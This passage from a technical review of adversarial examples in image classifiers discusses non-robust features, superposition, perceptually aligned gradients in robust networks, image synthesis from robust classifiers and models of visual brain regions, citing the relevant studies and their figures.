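| Robust network, from photographs | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Robust network, from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

Pictures made from photographs with the standard network still tended to look like the unrelated photographs they started from, yet a new network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Pictures made from noise are similar to fooling images, since they do not resemble the pictures whose activations they match. A network trained on them still reached 45.6%, so changes to noise can also contain patterns found in real photographs. Pictures made with the robust network gave some robustness to a network trained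 on them in the ordinary way, though much less than adversarial training, which achieved 70.9% at a budget of 0.5.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature is only truly useful if it is also useful in other kinds of learning. They trained networks on such pictures using ordinary classification and three self-supervised methods, which need no labels: matching different versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches (masked image modelling) and removing added noise (diffusion modelling). They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learnt and tested it on ordinary pictures.

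Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of learning achieved with the original CIFAR-10 pictures. For pictures with robust features, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79. For pictures with non-robust features, the ratio was 0.43 for contrastive learning, and the lowest of the four was 0.31. Adversarial images also transferred well between architectures trained as classifiers but poorly between different kinds of learning. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of learning rather than real features.

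This comparison is less even than it seems, because the L2 change was limited to 0.5 for the non-robust CIFAR-10 pictures but not limited for the robust ones. A robust "frog" picture could therefore look like a frog, while a non-robust one still showed an unrelated object with a faint pattern on top. A network that only has to fill in patches or match two versions of a picture can do so mostly from the visible object, so its failure to learn the pattern does not mean that the pattern is absent from real frogs.

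The results show that such features are useful in a narrower way than visible ones, and that the separation is not complete. Li and colleagues made adversarial images with a contrastive loss and tested them on a classification task. The full contrastive loss reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified loss that just moved the altered picture's representation away from the original's reduced it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

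Li and colleagues also doubt that the robust training set gives much robustness. They measured 18.9% accuracy for an ordinary classifier trained on this set when it was attacked using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The self-supervised networks did worse, with 0.2% for contrastive learning under an L∞ budget of 4 levels. They infer that robust features in the data are not enough and that the training method also has weaknesses.

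Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation for this gap. The robust pictures apparently still contained fragile patterns, which ordinary training learned again. In their replication, a classifier trained on the robust pictures had 2.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network behind those pictures. But only 9.6% of the successful attack images had a ratio below 0.1, so most of them seemed to use features shared with other networks rather than quirks of one network. Pictures made from this classifier's own activations also looked much more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one.

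### One change for many photographs

If adversarial changes contain patterns of the target class, one might expect to see them. A change made for a single photograph depends heavily on what that photograph already contains, so a pattern common to the whole class may be hard to make out. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), therefore searched for one change that would make a standard network assign the same target class to many different photographs:

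$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[P(I + p \to t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p\|_2 \le \eta$$

Here $I$ is a photograph, $p$ is the shared change and $t$ is the target. The method uses 256 random photographs from ImageNet and one seed photograph. Each step gives equal weight to the gradient for the seed and the average gradient for 31 of the other photographs. If the photograph-specific parts of the gradients are unrelated, averaging over 31 photographs shrinks them to about 18% of their size, while any shared part remains. The method carries over some of the previous gradients, as momentum does, and reverses a step if the opposite direction raises the target's probability more. It then projects the change back to an L2 length of 10, and stops once the average probability of the target reaches 80%.

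With VGG-16, a standard network, shapes that people can connect with the target, such as nails, gradually appeared in the change to the image. Jalwana and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the view that standard networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. They suggest that ordinary adversarial changes contain the same shapes in a primitive form.

However, their clearest pictures come partly from a second procedure. Every 50 steps, the method finds the regions of the change that most strongly activate the network's convolutional layers, multiplies them by five and removes the rest. This uses no outside knowledge of what a nail looks like, but it favours compact shapes over patterns spread across the picture. The budget is also more than three times the usual L2 budget for ImageNet, enough to change every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 6.6 levels. The results show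 that a standard network responds to some recognisable shapes, but not that such shapes make up most of a small change to a single photograph. The relabelling experiments work even if people can see nothing in the change. Recognisable changes are much easier to obtain from robust networks.

### Features that share dimensions

More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the superposition hypothesis, an account of how networks store features, to explain adversarial images. A layer with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but under this hypothesis it may be able to represent many more than $n$ features if most of them are absent from any one picture. The features' directions then overlap, so a feature that is present also slightly activates others that are not. A network can suppress this interference by subtracting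 a constant from each feature's activation, as long as the total interference stays small.

An invented example shows how an attacker can break this arrangement. A layer with 100 dimensions stores 201 features. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, and the typical overlap between two of them must be at least 0.07. Suppose the target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of the 200 others, so that the network computes its activation as

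$$\text{activation} = \max\Big(0,\; a_t + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{200} a_i - 0.3\Big)$$

where $a_t$ is the strength of the target feature in the picture and $a_i$ that of another feature. If an ordinary picture contains three of the other features at full strength, they contribute 0.3, and the constant cancels this exactly. If it contains only the target feature, the activation is 0.7.

Suppose an attacker starts with a picture that contains none of these features and raises each of the 200 others by 0.05. Together they contribute 1, so the activation is again 0.7, although the target is still absent. With the picture treated as a list of feature strengths, this change has an L2 length of 0.71, whereas adding the target at full strength would take a change of length 1. The mathematical guarantees for this way of storing features assume random combinations, in which interference mostly stays small,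 but an attacker chooses the combination deliberately. A false activation in one layer can then add to the interference in the next.

Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind in toy models in 2022. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops the same idea for attacks made with PGD. It defines features as being in superposition when they interfere with one another but the network can still use them. It leaves open whether networks only reduce the interference through nonlinear operations or also make use of it.

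Superposition explains how many faint changes can add up to a confident mistake, and it could account for both bugs and transferable images. An attack on one network will also work on another if the data lead both to arrange their features similarly, but not if their arrangements differ. But interference alone does not explain the fixed-target result. In the example, the altered picture contains traces of 200 features with no special connection to the target class, so a new network could learn to recognise those traces without learning anything about real frogs. It would learn about real frogs only if its own features overlapped in a similar way, so that the same mixture of traces activated its frog feature. Superposition therefore accounts for the result only if the data shape how different networks arrange their features.

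## What the images show about robust networks

The patterns that BIM adds to photographs to fool a standard network look like faint static to people, but another network can learn from them to recognise real frogs. Running the same L2 loop with a large budget on an adversarially trained network often produces something that people recognise as the new class.

### Budgets far beyond those in training

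In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked standard and robust networks with the same budgets, most of which were far larger than those used in training. They started from test pictures and used PGD to maximise the loss, with no target class. Their L2 budgets are in the table, where we assume 224 × 224 pixels for Restricted ImageNet.

| Pictures | Budget in training | Budget for the images | Ratio | Change per value, spread evenly |
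|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 36 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 | 22 levels |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 | 26 levels |

On the standard networks, the altered images looked like noisy versions of the originals. On the robust networks, they showed typical characteristics of another class, and many could pass for real examples of it. Networks trained for L∞ robustness gave similar images. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye and did not ask other people to label the pictures.

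Budgets of this size are large enough to change what a picture shows. On MNIST, a budget of 4 lets the attack turn sixteen pixels from black to white. The other two budgets are between a third and two fifths of the distance from a typical photograph to plain grey, so the attack can rework a photograph without erasing it. Attacks on the standard networks used the same budgets in full but added only static.

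The difference already appears in a single gradient. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradient as an image, the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other relevant parts of the object, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest.

Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the term covers several observations. Some researchers mean that one gradient highlights the parts of a picture that matter to people, and others that following the gradient for many steps draws the target class. The second claim is stronger, because the gradient has to stay meaningful along the whole path. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. The Restricted ImageNet network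 had learnt to resist changes of length 1, yet following its gradients over a distance of 40 still produced a recognisable image.

### Drawing a whole class

If the loop can turn a dog into a convincing bird, it may also be able to draw a bird from scratch. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with seeds that already had the rough colours and layout of the class. For each class $y$ they computed the average picture $\mu_y$ and the covariance $\Sigma_y$, which records how pixel values vary together, and drew a random seed from the matching Gaussian:

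$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

For ImageNet, they fitted the Gaussian to shrunken images and enlarged the seeds afterwards. The targeted L2 loop then raised the probability of class $y$ on a robust ResNet-50. The loop took 60 steps of size 0.5 with a budget of 30 on CIFAR-10, and 60 steps of size 1 with a budget of 40 on ImageNet. The networks had been trained with budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

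The resulting pictures are varied and often realistic. Santurkar and colleagues compared their quality with that of pictures from two generative adversarial networks (GANs), BigGAN and WGAN-GP. A GAN learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Two common measures of picture quality use the Inception image classifier. The Inception Score is high if the classifier labels each picture confidently and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the classifier's internal activations for generated and real pictures, and a lower distance is better.

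| Score | Real pictures | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |
| FID, ImageNet | – | 7.4 | – | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN on Inception Score but does much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues convincingly attribute this to their loop, which makes pictures that a classifier labels confidently. Such pictures tend to affect other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception Score, so the poor FID is the better guide to realism. Resolution also matters, since BigGAN's Inception Score is only 166.5 at 128 pixels a side. The comparison used BigGAN pictures with 256 pixels a side and robust classifier pictures with 224.

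Part of the realism may come from the seeds. Santurkar and colleagues do not report scores for the seeds alone, or for a standard network that starts from the same seeds. But the seeds cannot be the whole explanation, because the loop also turned photographs of one class into images of another and hand-drawn sketches into plausible animals.

The network used to make the ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly, but it had learnt enough about a thousand classes to be used to make pictures of them.

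A failed run shows that robust features need not be part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers only to tell horses from zebras. With the L2-robust classifier, the loop added or removed stripes, as hoped. The L∞-robust classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the loop changed the pictures to match. A person can see this mistake in the finished picture, whereas in a standard network an equally misleading association could be hidden in changes that look like noise.

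### One feature at a time

A class score combines many features, so a picture of a class does not reveal what each of them responds to. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, therefore applied the loop to single features. They took the activations $R(x)$ in the last layer before the class scores, chose one of them, and searched for a change that made it as large as possible:

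$$\max_\delta\; R(x_0 + \delta)_i$$

The seed $x_0$ was either noise or a randomly chosen photograph, and each run took 200 steps of length 1. The robust ResNet-50 networks were trained against L2 changes of length 3. On ImageNet, the robust network was 57.9% accurate on clean pictures and 35.2% accurate under attack at that budget, compared with 76.1% and 0.1% for the standard network.

On the robust networks, maximising the same feature from different seeds produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes for one feature and red limbs for another. The test photographs that activated a feature most strongly showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that the loop had found what the feature normally responds to. When Engstrom and colleagues stopped the loop as soon as the chosen feature's activation exceeded all the others, the original photograph was still visible, with stripes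 added. On the standard networks, the activation also rose easily, but the images either still looked like their seeds or contained abstract patterns.

They also ran the activation-matching search that Ilyas and colleagues had used to make training sets. On a standard network, the result again often looked like the starting picture. On a robust network, it looked like the picture whose activations it matched, even when that picture came from a class that was not in the network's training data.

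A further test limited the L2 length of the change. On the standard network, the search could match the activations closely while staying near the starting picture. On the robust network, it could not match them closely until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Robust training therefore has an effect beyond that budget, where pictures that look different still tend to have different activations.

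Engstrom and colleagues object to extra search rules, such as the blurring that Nguyen and colleagues tried, because they make it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network and which from the rule. Their own search adds no such rule, so the differences between the images from their two kinds of network must come from the networks.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the network pictures made by nearly the same loop that later draws the images. The recognisable results might therefore be a side effect of that training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the picture:

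$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary network trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging over such wide noise makes the answer change slowly, and this leads to a guarantee. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest smoothed probabilities, no L2 change shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

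can alter the top class, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 40, taking 300 steps of size 0.7. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image and raised the target class's raw score, which produced clearer images than using the cross-entropy loss. The images resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced noise. Images generated from seeds fitted to the target class also resembled it but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

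The amount of smoothing affected the composition. At $\sigma = 1$, the loop tended to produce a single example of the target, while at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered parts of the target over the picture. A likely reason is that wide noise hides small details, so a part raises the smoothed score only if it belongs to a larger shape.

These results show that recognisable images do not depend on adversarial training. They may not come from the network alone, however, because the search also uses noise. Averaging 20 gradients shrinks the parts that depend on each copy's particular noise to about 22% of their size, much as averaging over photographs did for Jalwana and colleagues. Even with one noisy copy per step, the loop averages over 300 copies during a run, and the pictures were only slightly less developed. Kaur and colleagues do not show what images the noise-trained network would produce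 without noise in the search. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect the training itself to have some effect, since its analysis finds that training on Gaussian noise contains an objective that aligns gradients.

### Why training for robustness might help people see

Tsipras and colleagues explain the images by proposing that a robust network learns to ignore small pixel changes, as people do. An attacker therefore cannot raise the target's score with a faint pattern and has to make a larger change that people can see.

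Tsipras and colleagues use a simple problem to show that this can reduce accuracy. One number in each picture is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Many other numbers are only weakly related to the class. If there are 900 of these, each with a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1, a single one predicts the class 54% of the time, but their average predicts it 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attack that moves every number by 0.2 reverses the average and reduces its accuracy to 0.1%, while the first number is still right 95% of the time. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on such a problem has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

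With an L2 budget, the same numbers lead to the opposite conclusion. Bringing the average to zero means changing each of 900 numbers by 0.1, a change with an L2 length of 3, while bringing the first number to zero takes a change of only 1. Under an L2 budget of 1.5, the average is still right 93% of the time, while the first number is never right. A combination of many weak clues is therefore not fragile under every norm. The two-number example in the previous section is the better model for L2, because its fragile number hardly varies between pictures.

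A network that ignores small changes also won't necessarily produce images of recognisable objects. It could ignore every faint pattern and still respond to large blobs that mean nothing to people. Srinivas and colleagues try to connect robustness to recognisable images by asking which directions a robust network remains sensitive to.

Real pictures are assumed to lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface changes one plausible picture into another, for instance by turning a dog's head, while moving off it adds something like static. A network is relatively robust off the manifold if random changes away from the surface affect its output much less than random changes in general.

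For small changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. Let $g$ be the gradient and $u$ a small Gaussian change with standard deviation $\sigma$. The output changes by about $g^\top u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. If $u$ keeps only its off-manifold part, the average square is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$, where $g_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points away from the surface. The ratio is

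$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

and it is small exactly when the gradient lies mostly along the surface. This is a demanding condition. If CIFAR-10 photographs varied locally in 20 of the 3,072 possible directions, a random gradient would have less than 1% of its squared length along the surface.

An invented example shows why robust training would move a network towards this condition. Suppose every training picture consists of two numbers and the second is always zero. A linear classifier gives each picture the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Ordinary training leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because $w_2$ has no effect on any training picture's score. With weights of (3, 4), the picture (1, 0) has a score of 3 and lies 3/5 = 0.6 from the boundary. With weights of (3, 0), the score is the same but the distance is 1. Adversarial training therefore reduces $w_2$ to zero,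 and the gradient then points only in the direction in which real pictures vary.

Srinivas and colleagues make a similar argument for deep networks. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network still has to classify the training pictures, so it keeps only the sensitivity that helps with this. Too strong a penalty would remove useful sensitivity too. They therefore distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and perceptual alignment.

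Some parts of a picture don't affect its label. A photograph of a dog on a beach would still show a dog if the beach changed. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of a picture the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold, and propose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie there. The division does not always exist, because in a dataset with many varied classes the background may itself be a clue to the class.

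In their experiments, networks trained by penalising large gradients, by randomised smoothing and by adversarial training were all relatively robust off the manifold. The more robust they were in this sense, the more closely their gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. This comparison gives a number instead of a judgement by eye, but its standard is another network rather than a group of people.

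The proposal explains patterns that exist only because training left some directions alone, but it fits less well with the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A faint pattern that helps to identify real frogs belongs to the signal, yet people do not see it. The problem devised by Tsipras and colleagues raises the same difficulty. All its numbers carry information about the class, so the best classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal manifold, yet that classifier is not robust to L∞ changes. Robust training therefore seems to remove useless sensitivity and also to give up some clues that are useful but fragile.

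### Do recognisable changes prove robustness?

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), by Ganz and colleagues, examines whether networks with perceptually aligned gradients are robust, the converse of the claim that robust networks have such gradients. According to Srinivas and colleagues, it found that training a network towards these gradients can make it more robust. This supports a causal link from aligned gradients to robustness, but it does not mean that every network with recognisable gradients is robust.

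For gradients of raw class scores, a counterexample takes one line. Add the same function $h(x)$ to every score:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + h)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + h)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Every probability stays the same, and so does the network's accuracy under any attack. But the gradient of the target's score is now $\nabla S_t + \nabla h$, which can look like anything if $\nabla h$ is large. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting a classifier's loss or accuracy. This is a reason for some caution about pictures made by raising a raw score, as Kaur and colleagues did. Adding $h$ doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probabilities.

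Even a meaningful gradient of the probabilities doesn't show how near the boundary is. For example, a classifier might separate plain grey pictures with a brightness of 0.49 from those with a brightness of 0.51. Its gradient is easy to interpret because following it brightens every pixel. Yet a change of just over 0.01 per pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, reverses the classifier's answer.

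Attacks on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence from 2024, produced changes that resembled the target class, which made its claimed robustness more believable. A later evaluation found the defence far less robust than claimed, with masked gradients that had weakened the earlier attacks. Recognisable changes are a reason to test a network's robustness, but they cannot replace the test.

### What the search contributes

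A network without robust training can also yield recognisable pictures if the search favours them. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) does this by building the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a few large blocks of colour to single pixels, and adjusting all the layers at every step.

This favours large shapes because coordinated changes add up, while static mostly cancels out. Suppose one value in a coarse layer sets the brightness of a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all 256 pixels. If each has size 1, the sum is 256 when their signs agree, but typically about 16 when their signs are random. Coordinated changes therefore get a much larger share of each step than they would in a search over separate pixels.

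The plain L2 search is also biased, which complicates Engstrom and colleagues' objection to extra rules. It favours the pixels with the largest gradients, whether or not they form a shape. A standard network may respond to both large shapes and static, and the plain search finds the static first because static raises the score over a shorter distance. Robust training removes that short route, while searching over several resolutions makes the search less likely to take it. With either method, the picture of a bird depends on what the network has learnt about birds, but only robust training produces a network that resists attack.

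The settings of the robust-network experiments also differ widely:

| Pictures | L2 budget | Steps | Total length of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 class from a seed | 30 | 60 of 0.5 | 30 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, ImageNet class from a seed | 40 | 60 of 1 | 60 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet photograph to another class | 300 | 500 of 1 | 500 |
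| Kaur and colleagues, ImageNet photograph to another class | 40 | 300 of 0.7 | 210 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, single feature | 1,000 | 200 of 1 | 200 |

In some of these runs the budget has no effect. Sixty steps of 0.5 can move a picture by at most 30, so any budget above that doesn't limit the change. Two valid pictures of 224 × 224 pixels are at most 388 apart, so a budget of 1,000 allows any valid picture. The seed, the number of steps and the pixel range then determine how far the picture changes. This does not undermine the comparisons between standard and robust networks under similar settings, but it makes pictures from different studies hard to compare.

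Kawar and colleagues provide a useful measurement of how much a robust classifier adds when another model already keeps the picture realistic. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In classifier guidance, the gradient of a classifier pushes each step towards a chosen class. For this purpose, Kawar and colleagues used adversarial training on noisy pictures, stopping each attack as soon as it succeeded. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, the results were:

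| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover. Human raters preferred the pictures made with the robust classifier, and its gradients were easier to interpret. But the ordinary classifier had already produced most of the improvement in FID, so its gradients were evidently useful too when a diffusion model suppressed the static.

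Unlike a typical standard network, this ordinary classifier had also been trained on noisy pictures, and Kaur and colleagues found that noise can help to produce recognisable images. The diffusion model also received the class label directly, so the comparison measures only what robust gradients add to that label. Drawing with the label is a much easier task than drawing from the classifier alone.

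### Evidence from people and models of the brain

*Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested how people responded to pictures altered with robust networks under an L2 limit. The changes shifted what people saw. Most of these studies show sample pictures and leave the reader to judge them. Testing people's responses gives more direct evidence that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, because it does not depend on the researchers' own view of their pictures.

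McNeal and Ratan Murty applied the L2 loop to models of the visual brain. Each model predicts how strongly a small volume of a person's brain responds to a picture, using a linear formula applied to a trained network's activations. The brain data came from scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 pictures. The tests covered three regions, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared 14 ordinary pretrained networks with versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training.

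The models predicted brain responses about equally well, but differed greatly under attack. The iterative method could push an ordinary model's prediction for a face well outside the normal range with an L2 budget of 5, which a pilot test had suggested was too small for people to notice. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. The models based on robust networks were much more stable. A change made for one ordinary model rarely affected another, although both predicted responses from the same brain. Changes made for robust models transferred somewhat better, mainly to other robust models.

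At this budget, the changes made with robust models had little effect. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore fixed the size of the effect and increased each model's budget until the loop achieved it. The robust models needed larger changes, and these changes made sense for each region. For the face region, the loop made pictures look more like faces or less like them. To raise the predicted response of the scene region, it turned people into parts of the background. For the body region, it emphasised or removed body parts. The ordinary models reached the same effect with changes that people could hardly see.

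This last comparison is between large changes from robust models and small changes from ordinary ones, so size may explain part of the difference in how they look. Tsipras and colleagues gave their classifiers equal budgets, and their results suggest that a larger budget alone would not have helped the ordinary models much. Size also cannot fully explain why the changes from robust models transferred better, because random noise of equal size affected the other models less.

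All the responses in this study are predictions. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the altered pictures to anyone in a scanner, so they do not know whether the real face region would respond as the robust models predict. They present the pictures as material for an experiment that would test this.
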